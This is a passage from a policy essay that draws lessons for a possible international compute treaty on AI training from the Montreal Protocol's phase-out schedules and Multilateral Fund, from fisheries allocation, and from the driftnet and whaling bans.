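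The first limits for rich countries used 1986 as the base year. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these gases per head could delay the controls by ten years. The negotiators thus gave latecomers time to grow instead of a larger share at the start. The schedule for using hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a later group of gases, works in the same way, as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex C* shows:

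| | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base years | 1989 | Average of 2009 and 2010 |
| Freeze at the base level | 1996 | 2013 |
| First cut | 35% in 2004 | 10% in 2015 |
| Later cuts | 75% in 2010, 90% in 2015 | 35% in 2020, 67.5% in 2025 |
| Phase-out, with small exceptions | 2020 | 2030 |

The base for developing countries shows how easily negotiators can reward a build-up. In September 2007, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* set it at the average of 2009 and 2010, which were still in the future, so any extra use in those years would raise a country's limit.

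They did the same with HFCs in 2016. EFCTC's *Kigali Amendment*, a summary by a European industry group, gives the limit for most developing countries as their average HFC use from 2020 to 2022 plus 65 per cent of their HCFC base. If both are measured in the same units of warming, a country with average HFC use of 100 and an HCFC base of 60 would get a limit of 139. It could use 39 per cent more HFCs than its average before the limit had any effect. A second group of developing countries uses 2024 to 2026 as its base years.

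As expected, the generous formula left spare room under the cap. China's use in 2023 was only 85 per cent of the cap that took effect a year later, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*. CEEW, an Indian research institute, warns that inflated bases threaten the amendment's aims. The extra room may come more from the added 65 per cent than from a rush to build plants, so the Chinese figure supports the forecast about stretched totals better than the one about early building.

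Inflated bases do less harm under this treaty than they would in a fishery, because the limits fall over time. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, a permanent quota of one tonne a year is worth 20 tonnes today. If the quota falls evenly to zero over *N* years, its value is

1/*r* − (1 − e^(−*rN*))/(*r*²*N*)

where *r* is the discount rate. Over 20 years this comes to 7.4 tonnes, little more than a third as much. A country therefore has less to gain from building up its base, and less reason to fight over its share.

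The ozone treaty also benefited from substitutes that companies could switch to for most uses, and from members' restrictions on trade in the gases with countries that stayed out. The comparison favours a compute agreement that ends an activity, such as training above a threshold, over one that rations it indefinitely. States would also need an acceptable substitute, and existing models and specialised AI might not satisfy governments that wanted more powerful systems.

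### Rules without shares

Sceptics of a compute treaty can reasonably conclude from fisheries that talks over shares would delay or weaken it. The American foundation Pew Charitable Trusts argues in *Fisheries Managers Should Promote Solutions That Ease Debates Over Harvest Limits* that fisheries managers in the Indian Ocean spent so much time on allocation that they had too little left to set catch levels. Supporters can answer that a uniform threshold for training runs would not require dividing compute into shares.

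International rules for the sea offer some evidence for that answer. In December 1991, the UN General Assembly called for a moratorium on large driftnets on the high seas by the end of 1992. These nets could be tens of kilometres long and killed many dolphins, turtles and seabirds. The rule was the same for everyone. It hurt Japan, Korea and Taiwan most, but all three largely stopped using the nets. The United States had threatened trade sanctions, so fairness alone does not explain why they complied.

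Whaling is a less encouraging case. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. That left no quota to divide, but Norway objected and resumed whaling commercially in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling too. A state can reject a uniform rule if it values the activity enough and others can't stop it.

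A limit on each training run has another weakness. Developers might do many runs just below it, as the navies built many cruisers just below the Washington limit. If only the largest models are dangerous, thousands of smaller ones may be acceptable. But if many medium-sized runs can together produce the same abilities, states may have to negotiate a limit on the total, as they did for cruisers in 1930.

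With a uniform threshold, governments would at least argue over one number instead of each defending its own percentage. The leading states would still prefer a threshold above what their rivals could reach, and their rivals might want one low enough to hold the leaders back. But raising the threshold to satisfy one country would raise it for every developer in the world, which makes it a poor way to settle a single complaint.

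### Paying for restraint

States could also pay each other to accept a limit. The Montreal Protocol's members set up a Multilateral Fund in 1990, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund based its payments for factories that made the banned gases on lost revenue and early closure, according to *Technological Change in the Production Sector under the Montreal Protocol* (2015), by the American climate policy centre C2ES.

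Recipients had some freedom in how they spent this money. China used part of it for a plant that made HFC-134a, a substitute that does not harm the ozone layer but warms the climate, and that was later limited too. A payment to stop one kind of AI development could likewise fund another kind that governments would later want to restrict.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes what leading AI states could offer other countries: resources for building AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; or some of the profits or tax revenue. The paper suggests that leading states could make these benefits conditional on safety rules, which would give other countries a reason to join an agreement.

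Each form of compensation for restraint has different drawbacks. Computing power gives the recipient the most independence, but could help it train the models that the agreement forbids. Access to a finished system is safer for the provider, which can cut it off at any time, but the recipient may not trust the offer for that reason. Money avoids both problems, though a leading state's taxpayers may object to paying.

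A payment also has to give a country something it wouldn't otherwise get. Suppose a government expects to gain 10 from developing its own large models and 7 from the AI it can use under a treaty. It needs a payment worth at least 3 to accept. If companies would sell it access to the best systems anyway, that access is already part of the 7 and can't serve as the payment. Dennis and colleagues warn more generally that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI's benefits quickly.

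They also warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to coerce weaker ones, so it matters who controls the payments as well as how large they are. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the Multilateral Fund's executive committee. But under the draft by Scher and colleagues, other countries would have to rely on a council led by the United States and China to keep the benefits coming.

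The fund's history suggests that, under a compute agreement, the most money would go to states that could build a chip industry or large data centres of their own. China and India could ask the fund for money because they might otherwise have made large amounts of the gases. A poor country with no chips has little to give up, so it would get little if the leading states paid only for restraint.
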